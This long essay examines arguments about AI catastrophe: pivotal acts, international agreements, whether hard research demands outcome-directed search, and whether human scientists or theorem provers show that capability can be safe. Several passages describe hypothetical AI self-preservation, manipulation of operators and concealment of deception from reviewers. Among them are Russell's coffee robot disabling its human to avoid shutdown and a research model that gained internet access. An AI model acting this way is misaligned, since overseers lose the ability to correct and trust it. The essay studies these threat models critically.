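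People who think a pivotal act is necessary worry that every extra step and participant could fail or cause delay, when they already expect careful projects to be slower than careless ones. They think only a few specific courses of action would lead to survival. Those who favour gradual change answer that engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, not a single intervention. The analogy is reasonable for accidents, but a power station does not have competitors trying to get round its safety measures.

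In 2022, eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The need for a pivotal act was one of the claims they disagreed with most. Of the five written comments on it, one was mostly in agreement, two were unclear and two were in disagreement. The team thought somebody must end the acute risk period, but not that a small group must do so in one sudden move.

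They were more divided over weak pivotal acts. Three agreed that none exist, each with a condition, such as that "pivotal act" must mean a single powerful action. One disagreed and suggested that there might be engineering solutions without "high general-purpose agency". Two agreed that narrow AI is insufficient and three disagreed, one of them because narrow AI could help people cooperate. Eight colleagues at one company cannot represent the whole field, but their answers show that the conclusion depends heavily on how "pivotal act" is defined. Defining it as a sudden move by a few people excludes most of the alternatives that need only weak AI.

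### Agreement without a decisive AI

Governments might also end the period of acute risk by treaty, using AI only for routine work or not at all. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought that no politically respectable act would be enough and that worldwide monitoring was infeasible. He later added that the major developers all holding back would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

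In a discussion with Ngo about the history of arms control, Yudkowsky mentioned the failure of treaties on biological weapons. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that the great powers had not cared much about those weapons and had included no means of verification, whereas nuclear and chemical treaties did include verification, and it worked. He said the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be a pleasant statement of safety principles that everyone signed and then ignored. Yudkowsky found this very plausible.

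Ngo suggested that a pessimist in the 1930s might have expected that 30 years after the first nuclear weapon, people would be building them in their back yards and governments would be unable to stop them. Yudkowsky agreed that the world had handled nuclear weapons surprisingly well, but noted that nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. Developers have strong incentives to build AI, and Ngo himself expected AI to be harder to control because it is so much more useful.

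By the end of 2026, heads of government were openly discussing limits on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump gave no details.

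*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could supply some of the verification Shulman had in mind, but other countries have not yet agreed to them.

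Governments have also shown that they can restrain companies within their own borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government did not need an AI to do this. However, the controls restricted the use of finished models, and a ban on building them would have to cover other countries too.

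The laboratories' own pauses have been short. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate supports Yudkowsky's view that one careful developer can't gain much time by holding back.

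OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a more lasting arrangement, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

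These events are evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement that such measures were politically out of reach, and for Critch's expectation that outsiders would help regulate AI once they saw what it could do. They are weaker evidence that monitoring is feasible. The US and Chinese governments have not published a way to check whether either keeps its commitments, and the laboratories do not yet agree on what an inspector should measure.

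## The argument that hard tasks require a search over outcomes

If governments don't stop dangerous projects by agreement, somebody will have to use an AI to do one of the harder tasks. According to premise 3, that AI will need strong outcome-directed cognition. Yudkowsky doubted that he could get this across by argument alone. He compared it to learning that the order of numbers doesn't matter in addition. One child sees this from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1, while another has to move apples around a table and then try again with money. He didn't know which exercises would teach people about outcome-directed cognition, so he relied heavily on analogies. A critic can check some steps in his case, but others only illustrate what he believes. He and Soares meant the conclusion to hold by default, not by necessity.

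### Why training might favour general methods

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a rough way to tell shallow, memorised patterns from deep, general methods is to give a system a problem slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted his example to be a future GPT-4 that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He conceded that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, had already shown that these two skills are close together.

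The argument for deep cognition starts from the fact that a hard task contains many subproblems. An AI could learn a separate solution to each one, or a few overlapping methods that work on all of them. Yudkowsky thinks many training processes would find the overlapping methods first, because they are an easier way to solve many different problems.

Suppose a project has ten stages, and one of ten possible complications arises at each. If the right response depended only on the current stage and its complication, 100 memorised responses would cover the whole project. If it depended on everything that had happened so far, the last stage alone would need ten billion memorised responses. An AI that could work out a response to each complication as it arose would have to do so only ten times.

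This argument has force, and it gets stronger as tasks become longer and less like the training data. But it doesn't establish how long or unfamiliar a task must be before memorised patterns fail, and it leaves out an important source of skill. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating text that people wrote. In his example, which uses partly made-up numbers, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after further training that rewards good answers. Learning to predict text therefore doubles the chance about 156 times, while the further training doubles it only about eight times.

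A model that imitates human writing can write a good plan without searching for steps that work, because people have written similar steps in similar situations. Byrnes was describing the models of mid-2025, and he warned that this could change if developers relied much more on rewards in training. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of system, which learns more like a brain does and can't rely on imitation.

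Ngo objected that training builds only the traits it rewards. An AI that answers questions and rarely acts in the physical world gains little from a long memory or from knowing that it is an AI, so it would probably lack many of the traits it would need to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, an older language model. As he remembered it, its developers trained it on about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and it could then handle about 4,000. This shows that an ability can extend well beyond the range used in training, but Ngo was talking about traits that training had never rewarded, rather than more of something the model was already trained to do.

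### Red cars, handaxes and nuclear power

The next step in the argument is that general methods carry over to work that nobody trained the AI to do. Yudkowsky's red-car analogy illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it, because everyone already knows that a car's color makes no difference to driving it. The dispute is about whether designing a machine and outwitting the AI's operators are as similar as driving red and blue cars.

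Human evolution is better evidence, because it happened. In the story Yudkowsky told Ngo, early humans benefited from chipping flint handaxes, and then from outwitting one another. To outwit others, they needed a model of how people think, which they could also apply to themselves, and this helped make their intelligence general. The genes that spread on the savannah were enough for their descendants to build nuclear power stations, even though building them had never helped early humans have more children.

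Ngo asked how much reward an AI engineer would get in training for learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that humans didn't get nuclear power by being rewarded for it either. Ngo thought this depended on a peculiarity of humans, who inherit so little knowledge through their genes that each generation has to learn nearly everything again. That favours very general learners, whereas an AI developer can copy what a model has learned.

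Yudkowsky also considered whether an AI might do advanced engineering the way a beaver builds dams, using only specialised abilities. His answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". He noted that no animal has learned to smelt iron and make itself claws, even though iron claws would be useful. But he admitted that animals are an unreliable guide to AI. No animal has evolved to play chess, but computer programs play it very well without general intelligence.

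GPT-3 provided some evidence. In 2008, Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI to need separate training in many fields. Yudkowsky pointed out that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design. GPT-3 later turned out to be more general than even he had argued, despite its simpler design. Ngo drew a different lesson from GPT-3, because it could do many reasoning tasks while showing little agency. Both readings seem fair to me, at least for this one model.

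Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easy it is to separate them. Ngo replied that people who don't know how the skills work will also tend to assume they go together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything that can see can also hear. So ignorance about how the skills work doesn't favour either side.

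### AI that does novel science

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, rely less on analogy. They consider AI that can do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call such tasks "hard", meaning that very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed and that people can describe only the outcome they want, since nobody knows the procedure. The work also needs a wide range of skills, including some that the AI didn't learn in its initial training. Baking a cake from exact instructions isn't hard in this sense, even for somebody who finds it difficult.

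An AI that can do a hard task must have some way to recognise which actions lead to success. Nobody can list every obstacle in advance, so the AI can't have memorised a strategy for each one and has to work out strategies as it goes. The successful strategies have in common that they lead to the desired outcome, so Gillen and Barnett conclude that the AI will be "approximately consequentialist". It needn't recover from every setback. A walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall, and a research AI only has to recover often enough to finish the project.

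Proponents of this argument add that the AI will probably have to direct its own learning. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate hard-to-calculate quantities. Their earlier training could not have covered these methods. A person could decide what the AI should learn next, but would need to understand both the research and the gaps in the AI's skills. If the person approves whatever the AI requests, the AI is in effect directing its own learning.

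Human direction also takes time. If people still have to do a tenth of the original work at their usual speed, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. But Gillen and Barnett acknowledge that this is a trade-off. Developers who accept a threefold speed-up can keep much more control than those who want a hundredfold one.

Their conclusion also allows for constraints, so an AI could pursue an outcome while refusing to do certain things to achieve it. They worry that simple constraints will fail if the AI searches creatively for ways to succeed. For example, a ban on false statements still lets it mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A better rule against manipulation would refer to an outcome, such as whether people's beliefs become less accurate.

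This is the clearest argument for premise 3, and I think it shows that an AI doing such science must search over outcomes within its project. It doesn't show that the AI will have aims beyond the project. To show that, Gillen and Barnett need a separate argument, which belongs to premise 4, that training sets an AI's goals too imprecisely.

### The plan and the planner

In his notes on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares summarised one of Yudkowsky's points as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". If a few simple actions could save the world, people could already start on them. A plan that works therefore has to be long and clever, and has to bring about a narrow range of outcomes despite whatever goes wrong. Soares imagines a plan for founding a company that succeeds almost every time, which might include methods for analysing competitors' psychology and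 putting pressure on their weak points. Such a plan is frightening even if whatever produced it had no goals. The problem remains if the AI revises the plan along the way, alone or with people, as long as the arrangement as a whole still works.

Yudkowsky's time machine, which he has also called an Outcome Pump, is an extreme version of this idea. He doesn't think a superintelligence could equal it. The machine could in effect buy winning tickets in a truly random lottery, while a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. He used the analogy because people tend to imagine a superintelligence overlooking strategies they can see themselves. It shows that outputs can be dangerous even if no mind produced them. But it assumes a device that has already found the most effective outputs, so it isn't evidence about what a trained system would search for.

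Ngo argued that his hypothetical planner does outcome-directed reasoning without being outcome-directed itself, because it doesn't choose what to say as a way of achieving its own goals. Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce such a planner. He also worried that a plan that would kill or manipulate its operators in an imaginary situation might do the same in reality.

Soares pointed out that even if the planner were given the actual world as its next problem, it would still only describe its plans, whereas an agent would carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said a single line of code could remove that difference. He is right that a planner isn't safe merely because its problems are hypothetical. Still, a planner that had learned to reject harmful plans in imaginary situations might well reject them in real ones too.

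Ngo suggested training systems to spend 99% of their time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. To be safe, he argued, the share would have to be so small that the AI never completed the thought. The arithmetic supports him, because if an AI did a century's worth of one researcher's work, 1% would be a full year spent on manipulation.

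People could instead train the planner by rewarding plans they approve of. But this also rewards plans that mislead them into approving, so its safety depends on how well they can spot deception. Ngo also suggested letting the AI output only a short, high-level plan. Yudkowsky replied that a program that just printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" would be very safe, but that a useful outline would have to contain something people couldn't have thought of. He thought the search for that was the dangerous part.

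### Apples, oranges and lasers

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that effective plans must be coherent, meaning that their parts don't work against one another. Soares gives the example of a plan to trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. Each round leaves the planner with one fewer orange and no more apples.

Let *v* be the value of an apple to the planner, measured in oranges. The first trade is worth making only if 2*v* is at least 5, so *v* must be at least 2.5. The second is worth making only if 2*v* is at most 4, so *v* must be at most 2. No value of *v* satisfies both. Training that penalises such losses will tend to remove one of the trades, and the planner will then act as if it valued apples consistently. Mathematicians have proved more generally, under various assumptions, that an agent that avoids this sort of loss when outcomes are uncertain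 acts as if it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest average score.

We can infer very little from this about what the agent wants. A planner with *v* = 3 makes the first trade and refuses the second, and one with *v* = 1 does the opposite, but both are coherent. Even the original pair of trades makes sense for somebody who enjoys trading enough to give up an orange each round. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes makes the general point that if an agent can care about its actions as well as their results, every possible sequence of actions is coherent for some set of preferences.

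Jeremy Gillen answered that people usually know something about an advanced AI's goals before they apply these results. The AI has to be useful for certain tasks and able to cope with a wide range of obstacles, which rules out many odd preferences. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the coherence argument depend on the argument from hard tasks, so the mathematics adds little independent support for premise 3.

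Soares uses a laser analogy to connect coherence with danger. The light in a laser beam travels in step, which lets it hit a small, distant target. The steps of an effective plan work together in the same way, and the plan also includes ways to overcome obstacles, like a laser that can refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam with fog, and changing its goals is like turning the beam aside with a mirror. Developers want the plan to overcome almost every disturbance except these, which Soares considers a very unnatural thing to ask for, though not impossible.

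Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. He added that participants in a workshop had spent several days trying to propose a system that people could shut down, and every proposal had failed. Those failures are better evidence than the laser. But by his own account, the exercise works only for agents described in terms of expected utility, and critics doubt that trained AIs will closely resemble such agents.

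The laser analogy also leaves out the possibility that a planner can tell its operators from other obstacles. Many aircraft autopilots correct for wind but give up control when the pilot takes over, which shows that a system can correct its course in general while making an exception for people. It doesn't show that the same arrangement would work for a powerful AI, because an autopilot doesn't understand the pilot or look for ways around them.

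### Trained dispositions

Later critics have focused on this possibility. Byrnes agrees that a superintelligence would have some preferences about the future, and that these would make it powerful and dangerous. But he thinks it could also have preferences about what happens along the way. In one of his examples, an AI wants a person to end up with power. It might lock the person away somewhere safe, gather power itself and hand it over later. An AI that wanted the person to keep power throughout would have no reason to do this.

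He considers three reasons why such preferences might not last. AIs that care only about results might outcompete the others, but he expects one AI to become dominant, and thinks it could do so without caring only about results. An AI's preferences about results might overwhelm its other preferences as it reflects on them, but he has seen no compelling argument for this. The third reason, which he takes more seriously, is that training rewards results and so might produce AIs that care about nothing else. He hopes to avoid this with a different kind of reward, modelled on whatever gives people compassion and respect for norms, but nobody yet knows how to write one. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is limited, because he still expects future AI to be ruthless unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough. He added a note to his post acknowledging that he may have misread Yudkowsky, after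 Gillen objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed that an AI would care only about future results.

Gillen worried about what happens when an AI builds its successor. He argued that an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, but one that merely objects to committing murder itself does not. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, replied that somebody who really values integrity would try to pass it on and wouldn't look for loopholes. Gillen accepted that this could work if the AI started with the right values, but he doubted that anybody knows how to instil them robustly enough.

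In his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown, but its long-term goals don't have to be exactly right. He says its reasons for rejecting these opportunities could be quite alien, as long as it does reject them in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He compares this with image classifiers, which can make mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

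Carlsmith also questions the comparison with evolution. For most of their history, people couldn't have aimed at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn early in training what people mean by honesty and harmlessness, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. If they do, an AI might search very effectively for ways to finish its task and still reject some of those it finds.

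Carlsmith acknowledges serious weaknesses in this approach. An AI with some long-term goals might find the nearest harmful strategy that its dispositions don't forbid. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over to situations unlike its training, including the first one in which a failure could be catastrophic. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such dispositions in AIs smarter than people, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. His argument is compatible with much of premise 3, since his AI may still search over outcomes, but it weakens the link between premise 3 and premise 4.

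### Trusting one abstraction

In the later conversation, Ngo complained more broadly that Yudkowsky was putting too much trust in a single abstraction. He thought Yudkowsky had done this before with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making further improvements. That idea had been central to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. AI then advanced a long way through larger models and more computing power, without improving itself.

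Yudkowsky replied, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, that he had never claimed self-improvement was the only way for AI to advance, and that he still expected it to matter once AI was capable enough. He said his mistake was overlooking something simpler that could happen first, as someone might worry about whether an app can handle a million users when the company can't hire enough programmers to build it. Ngo answered that a forecast needs the extra premise that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. I think Ngo was right, because an accurate account of very strong outcome-directed AI doesn't establish what weaker AI can do before it arrives.

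Ngo also asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted, since people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolved on the savannah went to the Moon, and the tendency of people who want money to find ways round regulations. Ngo wanted predictions that were less obvious in advance. Yudkowsky said he wanted them too, but that humans and natural selection were the only two major examples of general optimisation available. He said he was less certain of his view than he would be of a law of physics.

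Soares tried to turn the disagreement into a forecast. As he understood it, Yudkowsky didn't expect people to spend long with "half-capable" AI, systems that do more than shallow pattern-matching but don't yet make dangerous, laser-like plans. Ngo hoped people could use this time to learn alignment in practice, and perhaps to end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky responded that his view didn't rule out a period of half-capable AI.

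He was firmer about the task of having an AI build a system that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. He thought the first AI able to do this would be laser-like and would end the world, even if a safer design could do it later. He considered the task about as hard as inventing a whole branch of engineering without many detailed simulations that take little computing power. This prediction is much clearer, but only an AI close to that level could show it to be wrong.

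## Whether human scientists show that research ability can be safe

Premises 3 and 4 should apply to human minds as well as artificial ones. People invented calculus, vaccines and nuclear reactors, and very few of them tried to seize power. Some scientists have gone into politics, but Angela Merkel, who has a doctorate in quantum chemistry, became Germany's chancellor by winning elections. If research ability doesn't give people dangerous aims, perhaps it won't give them to AI.

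Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives a popular version of this argument. Zador and LeCun think intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They say people confuse intelligence with that drive because our primate ancestors used their intelligence to rise in the group. Orangutans are intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun also assert, without giving evidence, that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

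The good record of human scientists is evidence that research ability can be safe, but what it implies for AI depends on why scientists have that record. An AI scientist might work much faster than a person, run as thousands of copies, and be trained in a very different way.

### Four explanations

Scientists may be harmless only because they lack the power to do much harm. Einstein couldn't have conquered Switzerland even if he had wanted to. If so, an AI that works faster than people and can be copied would not have the same limit. Ten thousand copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person, would do 500,000 years of one researcher's work in a year. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a public exchange from 2019, Zador argued that a robot would seldom gain by killing people, because they might retaliate. He added that an all-powerful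 robot wouldn't need to kill anyone either, since it could put a force field around its off switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

Scientists also depend on other people for salaries, laboratories and replication of their experiments, and those people watch what they do. LeCun said in the same exchange that laws, upbringing and the wish for social acceptance restrain people, and he expected AI to be easier to control because developers can change its objectives directly. An AI scientist would depend on its operators for chips and electricity, so on this explanation it should behave well as long as they can follow what it is doing, which gets harder the faster it works. If it works 50 times as fast as a person, a supervisor who leaves for an hour misses more than a working week of research.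 Copies of one model may also share faults, whereas human colleagues have different motives and often report one another.

Perhaps most scientists are safe because they don't want to hurt anyone. They have families, feel guilt and care what their colleagues think of them. If so, an AI's safety depends on whether training gives it motives that work as well. Speed and numbers matter less, though they increase the effects of whatever motives the AI has. A million copies of a kind scientist might be fine, but copies of an AI that lacks kindness would all lack it too.

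Or discovery may use little outcome-directed cognition. If so, an AI could become a great scientist without getting much better at steering the world, and running more copies of it would mostly produce more discoveries. Only this explanation contradicts premise 3, so Yudkowsky could accept the other three without changing his view of what science requires.

History can't easily separate these explanations, because nearly every scientist so far has been weak, supervised and human at the same time.

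### What evolution selected people for

Ngo has a better argument, which doesn't rely on scientists having behaved well. He thinks evolution prepared people far better for gaining power than for science, because they had to survive in a harsh environment and in groups that rewarded power-seeking. If evolution could still produce an Einstein, training that rewards science directly should bring an AI to Einstein's level at science well before it reaches the same level at taking over the world. Such an AI could be better at science than at gaining power, the reverse of humans.

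He also pointed to the genomic bottleneck, the limit on how much knowledge one generation can pass to the next through its genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, and each can be one of four, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. That is too little to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain, and parents can't write what they have learned into their genes anyway. Ngo thought having to relearn so much made people more agentic than they would otherwise have been, whereas an AI can start from a copy of what an earlier model learned.

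Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck, and suggested that an AI trained without anything like it might be slower to generalise towards taking over the world. But the bottleneck is also a problem for Ngo's argument, because he said that people would be much worse at novel tasks without it. If having to learn everything afresh is what made people good at novel work, an AI that skips this step might be safer but also a worse scientist.

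Yudkowsky's other reply was his handaxe story, in which science reuses abilities that evolved for other purposes. He said intellectual work is not special, because even handaxe-making is by default deeply connected to taking over the world if a creature learns it in a general enough way.

Ngo's own premise, that evolution hardly selected for science, gives this some support, since scientific ability must then have come from something more general. But skill at science may not transfer equally well to gaining power, just as many car drivers would struggle with a lorry even though lorry drivers can usually drive a car. Yudkowsky granted that Ngo's comparison was true in a broad sense, so the two were closer on this than they sound. They disagreed about how capable AI can become at science before it can also take over.

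Even an AI with no evolved desire for power may have a reason to seek it. Russell described a simple mathematical model of a machine that has no built-in survival instinct and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the machine off first, but the machine has a button that switches off the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, its expected reward is 0.99 coffees without pressing the button and 1 coffee with pressing it, so it presses the button.

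Any penalty for harming the person greater than 0.01 coffees would reverse the decision. LeCun had this sort of safeguard in mind when he said developers would have to be extremely stupid to leave it out. He also thought such instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives. Russell answered that developers already give machines the wrong objectives and have no hope of writing down the right ones in advance. Russell's example refutes the claim that only evolution can produce dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how often training will produce it.

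Jaan Tallinn, who was following the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, wondered whether differences between men and women were evidence that the drive for power comes from evolution. Yudkowsky doubted it. He said men may try to take over or save the world for unintelligent reasons, but sufficiently smart men and women reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

### Copying a safe scientist

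If scientists are safe because of their human motives, developers might try to copy those motives along with the skills. This is less far-fetched for language models than for most imagined AIs because, as *Foom & Doom 2* points out, language models get much of their ability from imitating people.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed this idea with Soares and wrote up their disagreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). They imagined a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 that had become capable of first-rate alignment research just by learning to predict text. Its developers then gave it around ten rounds of further training to act exactly as one researcher would. Both agreed that a perfect imitation would be safe, because the researcher is safe.

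Soares expected the actual result to be dangerous by default. When researchers go beyond what anyone knows, they have to ask what they are really trying to achieve, collect knowledge that might be useful later and remove obstacles. An AI that hasn't picked up these habits will produce work that looks right but makes no progress, such as decoding the same part of a neural network again. Human writing is full of examples of these habits, which are useful for almost any goal.

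The decency of the researcher, whom Karnofsky calls Alice, is harder to copy. Alice doesn't murder people to get money for her research, but neither would someone who secretly planned to conquer the world, because killing for money would be a poor strategy. An AI can therefore predict Alice's behaviour correctly without learning her real reasons. In a situation unlike its training, the AI tends to correct mistakes in its useful habits because it detects that it isn't making progress, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about decency.

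Soares was about 85% confident in this view. Karnofsky thought Soares might be right but considered the view much less likely, at least for some ways of training. The part about Alice also shows a weakness in the evidence from human scientists, who would behave much the same while weak and supervised whether they were kind or merely prudent. We have other grounds for believing in people's kindness, including our own experience of it, but we don't have those grounds with an AI.

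### From an ordinary mind to a great one

Yudkowsky usually regards the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein as tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds. Ngo used this view to argue against him, saying he expected narrow AI to become better at research than the village idiot before anyone built AGI. The village idiot already has whatever makes human intelligence general, and has nearly the same kind of brain as Einstein. Ngo therefore thought it would be odd if narrow AI passed the village idiot and then stalled before it reached Einstein.

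Yudkowsky replied that he suspected it would stall below both of them. He found it hard to picture a system with a chimpanzee's general intelligence and a superhuman talent for science. Ngo called this a strong prediction. To make the comparison clearer, Ngo replaced the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was far below that level.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test. Ngo suggested giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's, but Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. Even a later GPT that could hold its own against an economics professor wouldn't impress him if it had read all its arguments somewhere. He also thought that many published papers contain no real science, so good reviews wouldn't be an adequate test either.

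Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3 in scientific reasoning, which is evidence that this kind of training doesn't stop improving them where Yudkowsky suspected it would. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe. He told Ngo that if training on scientific papers ever produced a system with credible ideas about nanotechnology, its cognition was probably no longer shallow enough to be safe.

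The gap also affects how dangerous a system is. Yudkowsky called this one of the very rare cases where the difference between the village idiot and Einstein matters. He thought people could probably use some outputs of a village-idiot-level AGI, trained only on subjects like mathematics, without destroying the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

When Ngo asked how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, Yudkowsky said it might not get much further than it already has. Ngo found it a surprising coincidence that people are so close to the minimum intelligence needed for science. Yudkowsky thought this was expected, because a species starts doing science as soon as it is barely able to. Ngo answered that humanity looks more like a species barely able to have a civilisation, and that many of the inventions behind civilisation took far less intelligence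 than modern science. Tinkering can improve a plough, for example, but it would not lead anyone to relativity.

A rough calculation makes Yudkowsky's answer less strange. If IQ follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone's score fell by 30 points, only about one in 3.5 million would. In a world of eight billion people, that is a drop from nearly 11 million to about 2,300. The normal curve is unreliable at such extremes, but a modest drop in the average could clearly remove most of the people who make great discoveries. This bears on how much science depends on those people, but not on whether they are dangerous.

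Yudkowsky brought up John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing. Von Neumann had opinions about politics and was not a "hypernerd" who put all his intelligence into technical work. He also thought about his own thinking and helped develop the theory of utility. Yudkowsky expected more capable minds to reason more coherently and to be less affected by the oddities of human psychology.

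Ngo thought that specialised instincts can make a mind very capable. He argued that evolution could easily produce someone who beats von Neumann at football, art or music by selecting for the right features, and he saw no reason why science should be completely different. Some human examples support him. Paul Dirac was famous for caring little about anything except physics. Von Neumann himself had real political influence and served on the US Atomic Energy Commission, but he didn't try to take over the government. His case suggests that great ability often comes with breadth, but not that breadth leads to a grab for power, at least in humans.

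### Effort and insight

Ngo contrasted two pictures of discovery. In one, scientists deliberately choose hypotheses and test them. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with the consequences of the resulting ideas. The second picture would support the view that discovery needs little outcome-directed thinking.

Yudkowsky said flatly that the first was true and the second false. Insights come to people who have been looking in the right places, guided by intuitions trained on earlier successes and failures. Adults don't plan each step when they walk, but they learned to walk by falling over. Ngo conceded that the first picture probably fits human science better, though perhaps only because evolution never optimised people for science. In sport, which is closer to what people evolved to do, a coach can decide what to practise while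 the player relies almost entirely on trained intuitions.

Experiments are harder to fit into the second picture. To design one, a scientist has to search for a set-up whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true, and this is a search over real-world consequences, if only inside a laboratory. An AI could avoid this search by studying data other people have collected, such as results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky accepted that studying existing data might be less dangerous than active science, but he didn't know of any pivotal act that could be done that way alone.

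### How far the human case reaches

Human scientists prove that a mind can have great research ability without trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny this. They predict what will happen by default with the first sufficiently capable AI systems, which will come from training, not from evolution and a human childhood.

The tasks also differ. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a pivotal act would take somebody noticeably better than any human at engineering nanosystems. No scientist has had that much ability, so we have never seen how a person would behave with it. For AI closer to human level, the behavior of AI agents that already do research is more direct evidence than the lives of Einstein or von Neumann.

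## Mathematical proof as a case of high ability without dangerous goals

Ngo and Yudkowsky both treated mathematical proof as the area where an AI could most easily be both brilliant and harmless. A program such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so the AI gains nothing from learning to persuade people. It also doesn't need to know about the physical world, because the truth of a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on physical facts.

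A prover's search for steps that lead to the theorem is still a kind of outcome-directed cognition, but the outcome is a finished proof. The dispute is whether training can make such a search very strong while keeping it limited to mathematics.

### What Ngo, Yudkowsky and Soares expected

Ngo imagined getting a superhuman theorem prover without real-world goals by training an AI in which one part sets theorems and another tries to prove them, each improving in response to the other. He thought the prover might understand nothing except mathematics. He took encouragement from GPT-3, and said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training by trial and error in complex environments before they could reason.

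Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He also thought people use some of the same mental tools to prove theorems, make handaxes and deal with one another, so an AI that acquired those tools through mathematics might learn to manipulate people too. But in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said he could picture a prover that worked differently. It would memorise a huge number of shallow patterns that suggest promising steps, and a separate search program, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero, would choose which steps to try.

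Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 30 possible moves at each. A blind search would have to cover 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. If the memorised patterns narrowed each choice to two moves, a computer could easily try the remaining million or so sequences. Neither the patterns nor the search would need to include a model of the system itself or of the world.

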